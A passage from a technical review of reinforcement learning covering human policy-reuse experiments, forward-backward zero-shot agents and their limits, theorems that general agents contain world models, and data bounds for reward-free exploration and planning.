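The researchers ran another version to test a simpler explanation, that people are just slower to learn about transitions than about rewards. Participants chose their own route, and a new reward appeared in a place they had previously had no reason to visit, which changed the best choice at an intermediate point. Only a reward was different, but predictions based on the old choices would not include it. People did about as badly here as when the transitions changed, which is good evidence against the simpler explanation.

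The successor representation explains some experiments less well. *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* compares explanations of how people learned a maze within arm's reach. Two versions of the successor representation fitted their behaviour worse than mixtures of model-based learning and Q-learning did.

Other experiments have tested whether people use generalised policy improvement. In a 2021 study that Carvalho and colleagues also review, Tomov and colleagues taught people several tasks with the same transitions but different reward weights. In one illustration, a person learns what to do when hungry and what to do when groggy, and then has to choose when hungry, groggy and looking for fun. Participants had only one attempt at the new task, and they tended to reuse whichever old policy suited it better, even when a different policy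 would have been best.

*Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 38 people in a brain scanner. Participants chose between four cities, each with fixed numbers of three kinds of gem, and gem prices varied from trial to trial. Two cities were the best choices during training, but the new prices in the test made the other two the best.

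People still chose one of the two familiar cities in 69% of test trials, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two 93% of the time, so they weren't just repeating a habit. They also gave up little by reusing a familiar city. At one set of test prices, for example, the best city earned 90 and the better familiar one 80. People who remembered the other two cities less accurately tended to reuse the familiar ones more, so some may not have known enough about the alternatives.

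During the new tasks, the scans showed activity in visual areas and part of the prefrontal cortex that was associated with the familiar cities. The researchers also expected to find activity representing the numbers of gems, which would correspond to the features, but they didn't find any. At one set of prices, people chose the familiar city and the best city about equally often, which fits a goal-conditioned value function better. Each trial involved only one choice, so the experiment tests whether people reuse policies but not whether they store predictions over many steps.

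## Can one pretrained agent serve every possible reward?

Universal successor features let one network cover a whole family of rewards, but someone has to choose the features in advance. Touati and Ollivier, in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), proposed learning the features as well. Their agent first explores without rewards. When a user later specifies a reward, a short calculation turns it into a policy, with no further training or planning. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning, and they call an agent pretrained this way a behavioural foundation model, by analogy with large language models that people adapt to many tasks.

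### Two networks and a family of policies

A successor measure M gives the discounted time an agent will spend in each state under one particular policy. A new reward usually requires a new policy, which has its own M.

Forward-backward representations, or FB, use two networks and a list of d numbers called z. The forward network F takes a state, an action and z, and returns d numbers. The backward network B takes a possible future state x and returns d numbers. (If rewards depend on actions, x includes the action taken there.) Each z has its own policy, π_z, and the networks must meet two conditions for every z:

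$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z, \qquad M^{\pi_z}(s,a,x) = F(s,a,z)\cdot B(x)$$

The policy takes the action with the highest product of F and z, and the product of F and B gives the time that policy will spend in x.

Now suppose a user specifies a reward function r. The agent multiplies B(x) by the reward in x and adds up the results:

$$z_r = \sum_x r(x)\,B(x)$$

The value of any policy π_z under this reward follows from the second condition:

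$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) = \sum_x M^{\pi_z}(s,a,x)\,r(x) = F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r$$

If the agent sets z to z_r, the value becomes F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, which the policy for z_r maximises. That policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own values, so its values satisfy the Bellman equation for optimal values and the policy is optimal.

The three-cell row has a simple exact solution. Let B give each cell its own entry: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Then z_r is just the list of rewards, and F lists the discounted visits to each cell under the best policy for those rewards. If the left, middle and right cells give 1.5, 0 and 1, an agent in the middle cell has these options:

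| First action | Visits to left, middle, right | Value |
|---|---|---|
| left | 9, 1, 0 | 13.5 |
| stay | 8.1, 1.9, 0 | 12.15 |
| right | 7.29, 1.81, 0.9 | 11.84 |

The agent moves left and earns 13.5. With the same rewards, the agent that stored only the successor measure of "always right" kept moving right and earned 9.

Nearly all the difficulty in this solution lies in F, which has to contain the visits of the best policy for every possible list of rewards. In practice, F is a neural network trained on a limited sample of z, and it has to generalise to the rest.

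### Training before anyone names a reward

In a large world, the agent can't sum over every state, so it averages over its training data instead. F · B then estimates M divided by ρ, where ρ is how often each x appears in the data, and z_r becomes the average of r(x)B(x) over that data.

Training uses the Bellman equation for the successor measure. At each update, the program draws a recorded step from (s, a) to s′, an unrelated x from elsewhere in the data, and a random z. It then reduces the loss

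$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)\cdot B(x) - \gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)\cdot \bar B(x)\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s,a)\right]$$

where a′ is the action that π_z would take in s′, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The squared term makes predictions at successive steps agree. The last term raises the prediction for the agent's present state and action, which counts the visit taking place now. Without it, predicting 0 everywhere would give a perfect score. Since every recorded step reaches some state, every step teaches the network something, even if it leads nowhere anyone would reward.

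The program can reuse one recorded step with any number of z. Touati and Ollivier drew z from a rescaled bell curve. Their agents explored by picking a random z and following its policy for a while, except in the two mazes, where they moved at random. An extra loss keeps the entries of B uncorrelated and at a standard scale, because otherwise F could double while B halved without changing their product.

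This training uses no task reward, but each z stands for one, so *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* classes FB as "pseudo reward-free". The designer decides which rewards the agent practises for by choosing the distribution of z. Touati and Ollivier suggest adjusting it if the designer knows something about the tasks to come.

### What the theorem guarantees

If both conditions hold exactly for every z, the optimality theorem guarantees that, for any bounded reward function r, π_{z_r} is an optimal policy and F(s, a, z_r) · z_r is the optimal action value. The training data must cover everything the agent can reach, since F and B give no information about states outside the data. The discount also has to stay the same because M depends on it, so a user who wanted the agent to look further ahead would need to train it again.

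Trained networks meet the conditions only approximately. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the average error of F · B is at most ε from every starting state and action, the policy's return falls short of the best by at most

$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\max|r|}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, that is 30ε. The quantity being estimated averages 10, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require an average error of about a third of one per cent. This is a worst case and doesn't show how well the method works in practice.

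### Rewards that a goal input could not express

The goal-conditioned agent in the nine-cell grid could not represent the task "reach the far side but avoid the centre". An FB agent can represent it by subtraction. If the data cover the grid evenly, the agent sets z to B(target) − 5B(centre), and with an exact representation it then goes around the centre. If nobody knows how often each state appears in the data, the user has to set the size of the penalty by hand.

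Touati and Ollivier tried this in two mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The agents reached their targets while avoiding forbidden places they had not been told about during training. They also went to the nearer of two equally good targets when z was the sum of the two B values. Adding the stored values for the separate targets would not do this, because the agent can be in only one place at a time. These tests showed example routes and did not measure success rates.

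For single targets, FB's success rate rose with d, and the best version matched a goal-conditioned agent trained with deep Q-learning. In Ms. Pac-Man, the goal-conditioned agent failed completely until the researchers added hindsight replay, and even then FB learned faster. The game's 148 goals were screen positions, and B received only the agent's position, so the resulting agent could handle any reward that depends on its position but not, for instance, a reward for eating a particular pellet.

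### What a limited number of dimensions leaves out

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. For n pairs, M is an n-by-n matrix in which no row is a linear combination of the others, and a product of F and B with fewer than n dimensions can't reproduce such a matrix. Touati and Ollivier had already proved that n dimensions are enough. The nine-cell grid needs 45 dimensions, or 9 if the rewards depend only on the cell. A world with continuous positions would need infinitely many, while working systems typically use between 50 and 150.

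With fewer dimensions, some reward functions have a z of exactly 0. The agent then predicts a value of 0 for every action, whatever the true values are. Multiplying such a reward by a thousand leaves z at 0 but makes the true values a thousand times larger, so the prediction error has no upper limit.

A smaller representation can still be exact for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier prove that if B is fixed and F is trained perfectly for it, the policy is optimal for every reward in the span of B, meaning every weighted sum of B's entries. For any other reward r, the policy is optimal for r_B, the projection of r onto the span. This projection is the weighted sum closest to r, measured by the average squared difference over the training data.

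On the nine-cell grid, suppose B has only three entries, one for each column, and the data cover all nine cells equally. Projection then replaces each cell's reward by the average for its column:

- A reward of 1 throughout the right-hand column doesn't change, and the agent acts optimally.
- A reward of 1 in the top-right corner becomes a third in each cell of the right-hand column. In the bottom-right corner, the agent has no reason to move. It may stay there and earn 0, although walking up would earn 8.1.
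- A reward of 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row becomes 0 everywhere. The agent has no information about which way to go.

The projection also depends on which cells the agent visited. If the data contain few visits to a cell, an error in that cell's reward adds little to the average error, so the projection may fit that cell badly even if it is the only one the user cares about.

The loss from projection is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between r and r_B in any state, so an "arbitrarily large" error requires arbitrarily large rewards. In the last example, this limit is 20, and the true loss is at most 18, because the best policy earns 9 from the middle row and the worst earns −9. For rewards of ordinary size, the more serious problem is that the agent may be indifferent between a very good policy and a very bad one.

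How much this matters depends on which features B learns. The loss favours patterns that persist over long stretches of behaviour, so a small d tends to keep the broad layout of a reward and blur the details. In a four-room maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, and values computed with d = 75 were visibly sharper. Touati and Ollivier argue that broad patterns are sensible to keep, but they have no proof that training finds the best features.

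Some useful families of rewards need very few dimensions. Suppose twelve cells form a ring, like the hours on a clock. B gives each cell's position on the circle as two coordinates, and F gives the position that an action leads to. For an agent at one o'clock with a target at three o'clock, the product of F and B is 0.87 for stepping forward, 0.5 for staying and 0 for stepping back. Two numbers are enough to reach all twelve targets by a shortest route, even though the products are far from the true successor measure. A grid that wraps round at the edges needs only two numbers for each axis. So the lower limit on d applies to an agent that must be exact for every reward, and an agent that only has to rank actions correctly for a narrower set of tasks may need fewer dimensions.

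Other zero-shot methods face the same trade-off. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* computes the exact errors of several methods in a maze with 104 cells. Their total errors were similar. Successor features lost accuracy from approximating the reward or searching too few policies, while FB lost accuracy from approximating the successor measure.

### A moving target

Even with enough dimensions, training may not find the exact solution, because F has to predict which states the policy π_z will visit, and π_z depends on F. Each update to F can change the policy and therefore what F should predict.

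Ordinary value iteration also changes its policy as it goes, but every pass shrinks the largest error by at least a fixed factor, which guarantees convergence. Zheng and colleagues prove that FB's updates lack this property. They take an F and a B and rotate both by the same angle. The products of F and B stay the same, so the original and rotated versions predict identical visits. But z is not rotated, so the two versions may choose different actions, and after one update their predictions differ. An update with the shrinking property would have kept those predictions identical. The proof removes the usual guarantee but doesn't show that training fails, and whether FB converges remains an open question.

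The researchers also trained FB in a world with three states and three actions, using nine dimensions, which is enough for an exact solution. After 100,000 updates, the mean squared error in the predicted visits had settled at about 0.04 rather than zero. The predicted values also failed to scale and shift correctly with the reward, and other learning rates made this error larger. These errors had little effect on the policies, which diverged from the optimal ones by about 0.01 on a scale where 0 means identical.

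### One step of improvement

In Zheng and colleagues' alternative, one-step FB, F no longer takes z as an input, and F · B predicts the visits of the single policy that collected the data. When a user specifies a reward, the agent computes z_r as before and takes the action with the highest F(s, a) · z_r. In the three-state world, all the errors fell to about 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 updates. This problem is much easier because the policy that F · B has to predict never changes.

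However, the agent improves on the old policy only once. Suppose the data for the three-cell row come from an agent that moved at random, and the rewards are again 1.5, 0 and 1. In the right cell, staying scores 8.31 and moving left scores 7.75, because both scores are for an agent that moves at random afterwards. So the agent stays and earns 10, whereas the best policy crosses to the left cell and earns 13.15. More data or more dimensions would not correct this, because the predictions are already exact.

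Zheng and colleagues compared the two versions on 46 tasks across 10 domains. The table shows some of their results. The first four rows are average returns, out of a maximum of 1,000 for the three walking robots and 250 for the Jaco arm. The other rows are success rates in per cent. HILP learns to represent states so that the distance between two states reflects how many steps apart they are. TD-JEPA learns to predict its own future features.

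| Domain | FB | One-step FB | TD-JEPA | HILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 316 | 393 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 185 | 116 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 461 | 352 |
| Jaco arm | 10 | 22 | 13 | 20 |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 14 | 34 |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 4 | 19 |
| Single cube | 2 | 3 | 8 | 30 |
| Scene with drawer and window | 6 | 8 | 6 | 19 |
| Single cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
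| Scene, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 | 4 |

One-step FB did better than FB in eight of the ten domains. The paper reports an average improvement in zero-shot performance of 24% in its abstract, but 1.4 times in the caption to its summary of results by domain. The larger figure matches a plain average of the ten ratios, which falls to about 1.18 without the quadruped and the Jaco arm. On the single cube, both versions almost always failed.

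The comparison is still informative because the researchers implemented all the methods themselves, after finding that earlier papers reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. With good data, one round of improvement can evidently work better than a method that guarantees optimality in theory but never reaches it in training. In two ant mazes, however, both versions did worse when they learned from recordings of very poor behaviour.

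TD-JEPA chooses features differently. One network predicts the discounted sum of future features from the current state's features, an action and a task. The features train on the same loss, so they adapt to the predictor. But making all the features constant would trivially minimize that loss, so the method usually needs an extra loss to keep them distinct. FB doesn't have this problem, because constant features can't reproduce the successor measure. TD-JEPA beat FB on the quadruped, the Jaco arm and two of the tasks with objects, so it is a reasonable baseline, though neither method is better on every task.

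### How close is it to training on the reward itself?

The fairest comparison is with an agent that learns from the same data but is given the reward from the start. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2023, first released in 2022), Touati, Rapin and Ollivier compared FB and ten kinds of successor features with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, which they trained on the same data separately for each task's reward. They used 13 tasks with a maze and three simulated walking robots, three exploration datasets and 10 training runs for each setting.

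FB reached 81% of TD3's performance on average, and 85% with the best of the three collections. The next best method, which used successor features that change slowly as the agent moves around, reached 74%. The other eight learned feature sets performed inconsistently, and some failed in surprising ways. In the maze, features that encoded the agent's coordinates described its position perfectly but didn't let it reach a target, because a weighted sum of coordinates can reward going north or east but not stopping at a particular point. A complete description of the state therefore isn't always enough to represent a given reward.

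These results come from small, deterministic simulations, and the agents needed some reward information at test time. Except in the maze, they estimated z from 10,000 examples of states with their rewards. Zheng and colleagues used 100,000. The networks don't change at this stage, but someone has to supply or compute the rewards.

The data were also unusually varied. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) shows that FB tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, and that the problem grows as the dataset gets smaller and less varied. In one demonstration, Jeen deleted every leftward move from the recordings of a maze and tested FB on two targets that could still be reached without moving left. FB reached neither after a million training steps. A version that lowers the estimated value of unseen actions reached both, and this approach also did better overall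 on the standard robot benchmarks. The exploration data therefore limit which rewards an agent can serve, apart from any limit imposed by the number of dimensions.

### Humanoids and the choice of practice tasks

Most possible rewards for a humanoid body interest nobody, and a network that practises on random ones may waste its capacity on thrashing on the floor. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni and colleagues addressed this by adding recordings of human movement, which contain no rewards. An extra part of the training loss pushes the policies towards the recorded postures and movements. A user can then direct the simulated humanoid with a reward function, a pose to reach or a motion to imitate, because B turns each into a z. The researchers report results competitive with agents trained for each task. BFM-Zero, from Li and colleagues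 (2025), applied a similar method to a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

Much of these systems' quality comes from giving up some generality. The recordings give the agent a preference for human-like movement before anyone specifies a reward, so it should do best on tasks that people would perform with similar movements. In other methods, the preferences come from the practice rewards. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that trains on a mixture of rewards (based on target states, weighted sums of state variables and random neural networks) and learns to summarise any reward from a set of examples. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, half of the z values came from the B values of states in the data, which amounts to training the agent to reach those states.

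In training, a method called proto successor measures learns basic patterns that can be combined to describe the states any policy visits, without tying each policy to a reward. Once it receives a reward, it searches for the best combination. This search makes each new task slower and moves the method some way back towards planning.

### Finding a better z

An agent may have learned a good policy for a task but fail to select it. The agent computes z_r by averaging over sampled states, so with few samples the result can reflect accidents of the sample. Touati and Ollivier prove a bound on this error that grows with the square root of d divided by the number of samples. A larger d can represent more rewards, but the agent then needs more samples to identify each one. If the samples come from a different distribution than the training data, the agent can first fit a model of the reward and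 then average that model's output over the training data.

Tirinzoni and colleagues changed the formula to give much more weight to examples with high rewards, and Zheng and colleagues adopted the change. They multiply each reward by a weight proportional to e^{τr}, where τ is a constant that the researchers tune for each domain. With τ at 10, a state with a reward of 1 gets about 150 times the weight of a state with a reward of 0.5. This helps when the task is to reach the best states and stay there, but the optimality theorem no longer applies to the user's original reward. On the grid with the dangerous centre, a reward of −5 would get almost no weight, so the agent would walk straight through the centre, as the goal-conditioned agent did.

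Practice on the new task can also improve the choice of policy. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Sikchi and colleagues found that pretrained agents often contain better policies for a task than the one the formula selects. They keep the networks fixed and search over z for a few episodes, which is much easier than learning a policy from scratch because z has so few entries.

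Fine-tuning the networks themselves has had mixed results. Zheng and colleagues started TD3 from the one-step FB policy on two tasks, a quadruped jump and a scene with objects. This was 2.25 times as sample-efficient as training TD3 from scratch, and 40% more sample-efficient than the average for other pretrained starting points. Both the fine-tuned agents and TD3 from scratch reached the same final performance. Jeen found no consistent gain from 250,000 further steps of practice. When better recordings became available, agents that continued training on them did no better than agents that started from scratch.

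## What must an agent learn, and from how much data, to be ready for any goal?

*General agents contain world models* proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how the world works. This holds even if the agent chooses actions without predicting the next state, as goal-conditioned and forward-backward agents do. Anyone who can set the agent's goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities, without access to its values or its internal workings.

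### What an agent's choices reveal

The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is a set of states or actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals has depth n, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

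The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal ψ of depth at most n,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi, \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi', \psi)$$

If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at any goal that the best possible agent would achieve half the time.

Suppose wind now blows across the nine-cell grid, so that moving right from the centre works only with some probability p. An observer can find p by giving the agent an either-or goal:

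- start with "up", then move right from the centre ten times and succeed at most k times; or
- start with "down", then move right from the centre ten times and succeed more than k times.

The agent can return to the centre between tries, and nothing it does there changes its chance of success. Its only decision is the opening move, which commits it to one of the two options. If p is 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32 and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore starts with "down" for every k up to 7 and with "up" from 8 onwards. The observer can tell from that switch alone that p lies between about 0.74 and 0.84.

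A less capable agent gives a blurrier answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, it might not switch until k is 9, because "down" at k = 8 still gives it a 0.38 chance of success, which is more than half of 0.62. The general bound on the error is

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P̂ is the observer's estimate. Fifty tries make a goal of depth 101. With P at 0.8 and δ at 0.1, the estimate is then within 0.06 of the truth. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same precision if it can handle goals of depth 901.

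If every move has a fixed result, P is 0 or 1 and the error is zero, so a qualifying agent's choices on the original grid would reveal all 45 transitions exactly. But an agent can meet the standard while knowing very little about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability.

Recovering transitions from Q tables required nearly exact values and known rewards. This method needs only the agent's choices, but the agent has to accept some very unusual goals. The proof uses only a small family of either-or goals for each transition, not every goal of depth n.

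### Goals that require no world model

The same paper proves that the result fails for agents whose goals all concern the next state. Suppose an agent in the centre of the grid has to be in the top-middle cell one step later, and it moves up. It may know that "up" works 90% of the time, or only that no other action works better. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects. An observer therefore can't use the agent's choices to put any limit on the probabilities.

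Most of the goal-conditioned agents described earlier fall between these two results, since their goals are single targets to reach at some later time. Without a deadline or a discount, an agent can reach such targets while knowing little about its environment. On the original grid, it could follow one long list of moves that passes through all nine cells, whatever its target. A long enough list would work even if the "up" and "down" controls were swapped, so the agent's choices wouldn't show how the controls were wired. A discount rules out this strategy because it makes reaching the target later less valuable.

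### A test of the method, and what the theorem leaves open

The researchers tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states, five actions and at most five possible results per action. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 for goals of depth 10 to 0.032 for depth 100, but only to 0.031 for depth 600. With 500 steps, the error was still 0.155 at depth 600. These results are what one would expect if the procedure were recovering the agent's own beliefs, including its mistakes.

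Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error still fell with depth at about the rate the theorem would suggest, which makes the result more relevant to real agents, whose abilities are uneven. But the researchers built these agents to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment tests the extraction procedure and does not show whether ordinary model-free training would produce an agent that meets the condition.

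*General agents contain world models* acknowledges that its theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. An enormous table with an action for every history and every goal would qualify if its entries were good enough. The table would contain the transition probabilities only in the sense that someone could calculate them from it. The paper concludes that there is no model-free path to general agents. That is correct if "model-free" means lacking the information needed to calculate those probabilities, but the theorem doesn't exclude methods that are model-free in the usual sense of having no separate predictor.

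An agent also needs strictly less knowledge to handle new goals than to adapt to changes in the world, which the paper shows by combining its theorem with earlier work on changing environments. Suppose two features of the next state tend to occur together. An agent that knows how often each combination occurs can plan for any goal without knowing whether one feature causes the other. But if someone later interferes with one of them, the agent needs to know which feature affects the other.

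### Agents that see less or know less

Real agents rarely see the whole state, and many choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that fails half the time could be tossing a coin at every either-or goal, which would reveal nothing. Below one half, the error still shrinks with the square root of the depth, though the bound is looser.

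The result for partial observability applies even to an agent that can't tell any two states apart. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the centre and try moving right as often as the goal requires. It needs knowledge only for its first move, when it must decide which option is more likely. It can then achieve the goal without ever knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the theorem fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states, and that it might also fail if delay were penalized. The restriction to true states is serious because it is often more natural to define a camera-equipped robot's goals by what it observes.

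Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. On the windy grid, an observer could offer the agent a choice between several successes in a row and a single failure. If p is 0.8, the probability is 0.21 for seven successes in a row, 0.20 for one failure, and 0.17 for eight successes in a row. An optimal agent therefore prefers seven successes to one failure, but one failure to eight successes. These two choices place p between 0.79 and 0.82.

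Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent could have one failure rate for all goals. Small shortfalls compound over a long sequence, so an agent that does 99% as well as the best possible agent at each stage does 37% as well over 100 stages and less than 1% as well over 500. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and goal will exceed any failure rate below 1 once the goals are deep enough. This weakens the idea that even a poor agent must have an excellent model if its goals are deep, because the agent's failure rate is unlikely to stay fixed as the goals get deeper.

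They suggest assessing each transition separately, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Their bound is much tighter when the failure rate on those goals is low. For a transition with probability 0.8, with goals of depth 100 and a failure rate of 1%, it guarantees an error below 0.007, compared with 0.057 for the original bound. But with a failure rate of 10%, their bound never falls below 0.02, no matter how deep the goals are.

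Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in a 625-cell maze at transitions that passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent consistently found nearly optimal routes to the key and the door, but with the pen and paper it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The test requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is useful for auditing an agent in a simulator but not for learning how an unfamiliar world works.

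### How much exploration readiness takes

An agent that needs a model for every goal has to gather the data for it before anyone names the goal. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this costs. As in the reward-free problem described earlier, the reward function arrives only after exploration, and an adversary may even choose it. Each episode lasts H steps, and the policy's return must be within ε of the best possible. Their method has four stages:

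1. For each state and each time step, the learner gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 otherwise. It practises until it has policies that get there about as often as possible.
2. It picks among all these policies at random and records many more episodes.
3. It counts how often each action led to each state, which gives estimates of the transition probabilities.
4. When someone supplies a reward function, the learner uses the estimates to plan a policy.

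This kind of exploration doesn't use the user's reward, but the learner still practises on many rewards of its own. It can ignore states that are very hard to reach, because they contribute almost nothing to any policy's expected return. In one example, even the best policy reaches a certain state only once in a million episodes.

With S states and A actions, the number of episodes needed to prepare for any reward is proportional to S²A/ε², leaving aside the episode length and some smaller terms. Learning for a single known reward takes a number proportional to SA/ε². Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the extra factor of S.

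Suppose an action leads at random to one of 1,000 states. If the learner knows what each state is worth, it only needs to estimate the average worth of the states where it lands. The number of tries this takes, for a given precision, doesn't depend on how many states there are. If the reward is unknown, someone might later choose one that gives reward only in the states whose probabilities the learner has overestimated. The 1,000 small errors would then add up instead of cancelling out, and avoiding this takes on the order of 1,000 times as many tries.

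The proof uses a world in which this problem occurs at many states. The agent moves down a branching tree to one of n states, and each action there leads to one of 2n final states with nearly equal probability. For any of the n states, some reward makes it optimal to go there and makes the small differences between the actions there matter. The learner therefore has to estimate about n distributions for each action, each over 2n outcomes.

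The amount of data an agent needs depends on how random the results of its moves are. On the original grid, where every move has a fixed result, a learner given that fact could try each of the 45 moves once and be ready for any reward.

### A long list of rewards

Few users need an agent that is ready for every reward. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, compare that requirement with a weaker one, where the reward comes from a list fixed in advance. The learner still sees no rewards while it explores. The list can be very long, provided its length grows no faster than a polynomial in S, A and H.

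For any reward whatsoever, they prove that the number of episodes must grow at least as fast as H³S²A/ε² when transition probabilities can differ from one time step to the next. An existing method already achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, so the question is settled for worlds of this type. For a reward from the list, their own method needs a number of episodes proportional to

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon}$$

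The first term is the amount of data needed to learn for one known reward. A long list of rewards adds little because the data needed to get every entry right grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The full set of reward functions includes a number that require different knowledge, and this number is exponential in S, so its logarithm is proportional to S.

When ε is small enough, the first term dominates and the list requires almost no extra data. But ε may have to be very small. The table applies the formulas to a world with 1,000 states, five actions and episodes of ten steps. Rewards are at most 1, so the highest possible return is 10. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the table's numbers are useful only for comparison.

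| Allowed loss ε | One known reward | Any reward on a long list | Any reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10¹² | 5.5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

With an allowed loss of 0.1, which is 1% of the highest return, the second term cancels out the whole saving. The term is still far smaller than in the best earlier method with the same leading term, where it would be about 6 × 10²¹ here. The new method's figures are upper limits on the data it needs, and a better method or analysis might reduce them.

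### Environments with a simple structure

Large worlds usually have structure that lets an agent generalise between states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* studies linear environments, in which each pair of state and action has d known features, and the transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of those features. Being ready for any such reward takes a number of episodes proportional to d²/ε², ignoring the episode length. Learning for a single known reward also takes at least that many in the worst case, so the number of episodes scales the same way with d and ε in both settings.

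This result is less encouraging than the title suggests. An ordinary table with 1,000 states and five actions counts as a linear environment with 5,000 features, so d² is 25 million. The earlier formulas give S²A = 5 million for any reward and SA = 5,000 for one known reward. The gap between the two closes mainly because the hardest linear environments require a lot of data even for a single known reward. The benefit comes when d is small. With 50 features, d² is 2,500, however many states there are. But "any reward" then means any weighted sum of those 50 features, the same restriction that successor features have.

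### Planning with a learned model

These exploration methods estimate the transitions and then plan. Agents in larger worlds can do the same with neural networks. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with five methods that don't plan, using 23 reward-free datasets of recorded movement from two navigation environments.

Their planner, PLDM, turns each image into a list of numbers and learns to predict how an action will change that list, without having to reconstruct the image. Extra terms in the training loss stop it from giving every image the same list, which would make prediction trivial. To reach a goal, the agent looks for a sequence of actions whose predicted lists come close to the goal's list. It takes an action, then plans again from its new state. A new task needs only a new planning objective. To make the agent avoid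 a place, for instance, the researchers reversed the objective's sign without retraining any network.

One environment has two rooms joined by a door, and the agent must reach a point in the other room within 200 steps. The table shows success rates in per cent after training on three million recorded steps. One dataset contains no recordings of movement through the door.

| Method | Good recordings | No trips through the door |
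|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100 | 100 |
| Goal-conditioned, with intermediate goals (HIQL) | 96 | 26 |
| Goal-conditioned Q-learning (GCIQL) | 94 | 22 |
| Contrastive (CRL) | 89 | 15 |
| Goal-conditioned imitation (GCBC) | 86 | 8 |
| Planning with a learned model (PLDM) | 80 | 34 |

The planner did worst on good recordings. When the recordings included no trips through the door, it came second, but far behind HILP, which learns distances between states and didn't fail once. Evidently, an agent can also make good use of poor data without a separate world model.

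Planning had a clearer advantage when the agents were tested on maze layouts they hadn't trained on. Only the planner could find its way through these, probably because it had learned what happens when the agent meets a wall, which is the same in every maze, whereas the other methods had learned which way to go in particular mazes. The planner also used data most efficiently, succeeding almost half the time after only a few thousand recorded steps.

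Sobal and colleagues conclude that the planner was the only method to perform competitively in every setting. All their tests involved moving a point around a flat map where every action had a fixed result, and nearly all the tasks were to reach a given place. The results are good evidence about new layouts, but much weaker evidence about robots that handle objects or about rewards that are hard to express as a distance from a goal.

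### Prediction without planning

An agent can also learn to predict without planning. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) trained representations using the prediction tasks of model-based methods, which give a network much more to learn from than rewards alone. Their agent, MR.Q, estimates values from those representations and doesn't search ahead or generate simulated experience. With the same settings on every benchmark, it was competitive with both specialised and general methods. It had fewer parameters than general-purpose model-based agents, and it trained and ran much faster.

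Much of the benefit of a world model may therefore come from learning to predict rather than from planning with the predictions. But MR.Q learned from each benchmark's own reward, so its results show that prediction helps an agent learn a given task, not whether the agent would be ready for a different one.

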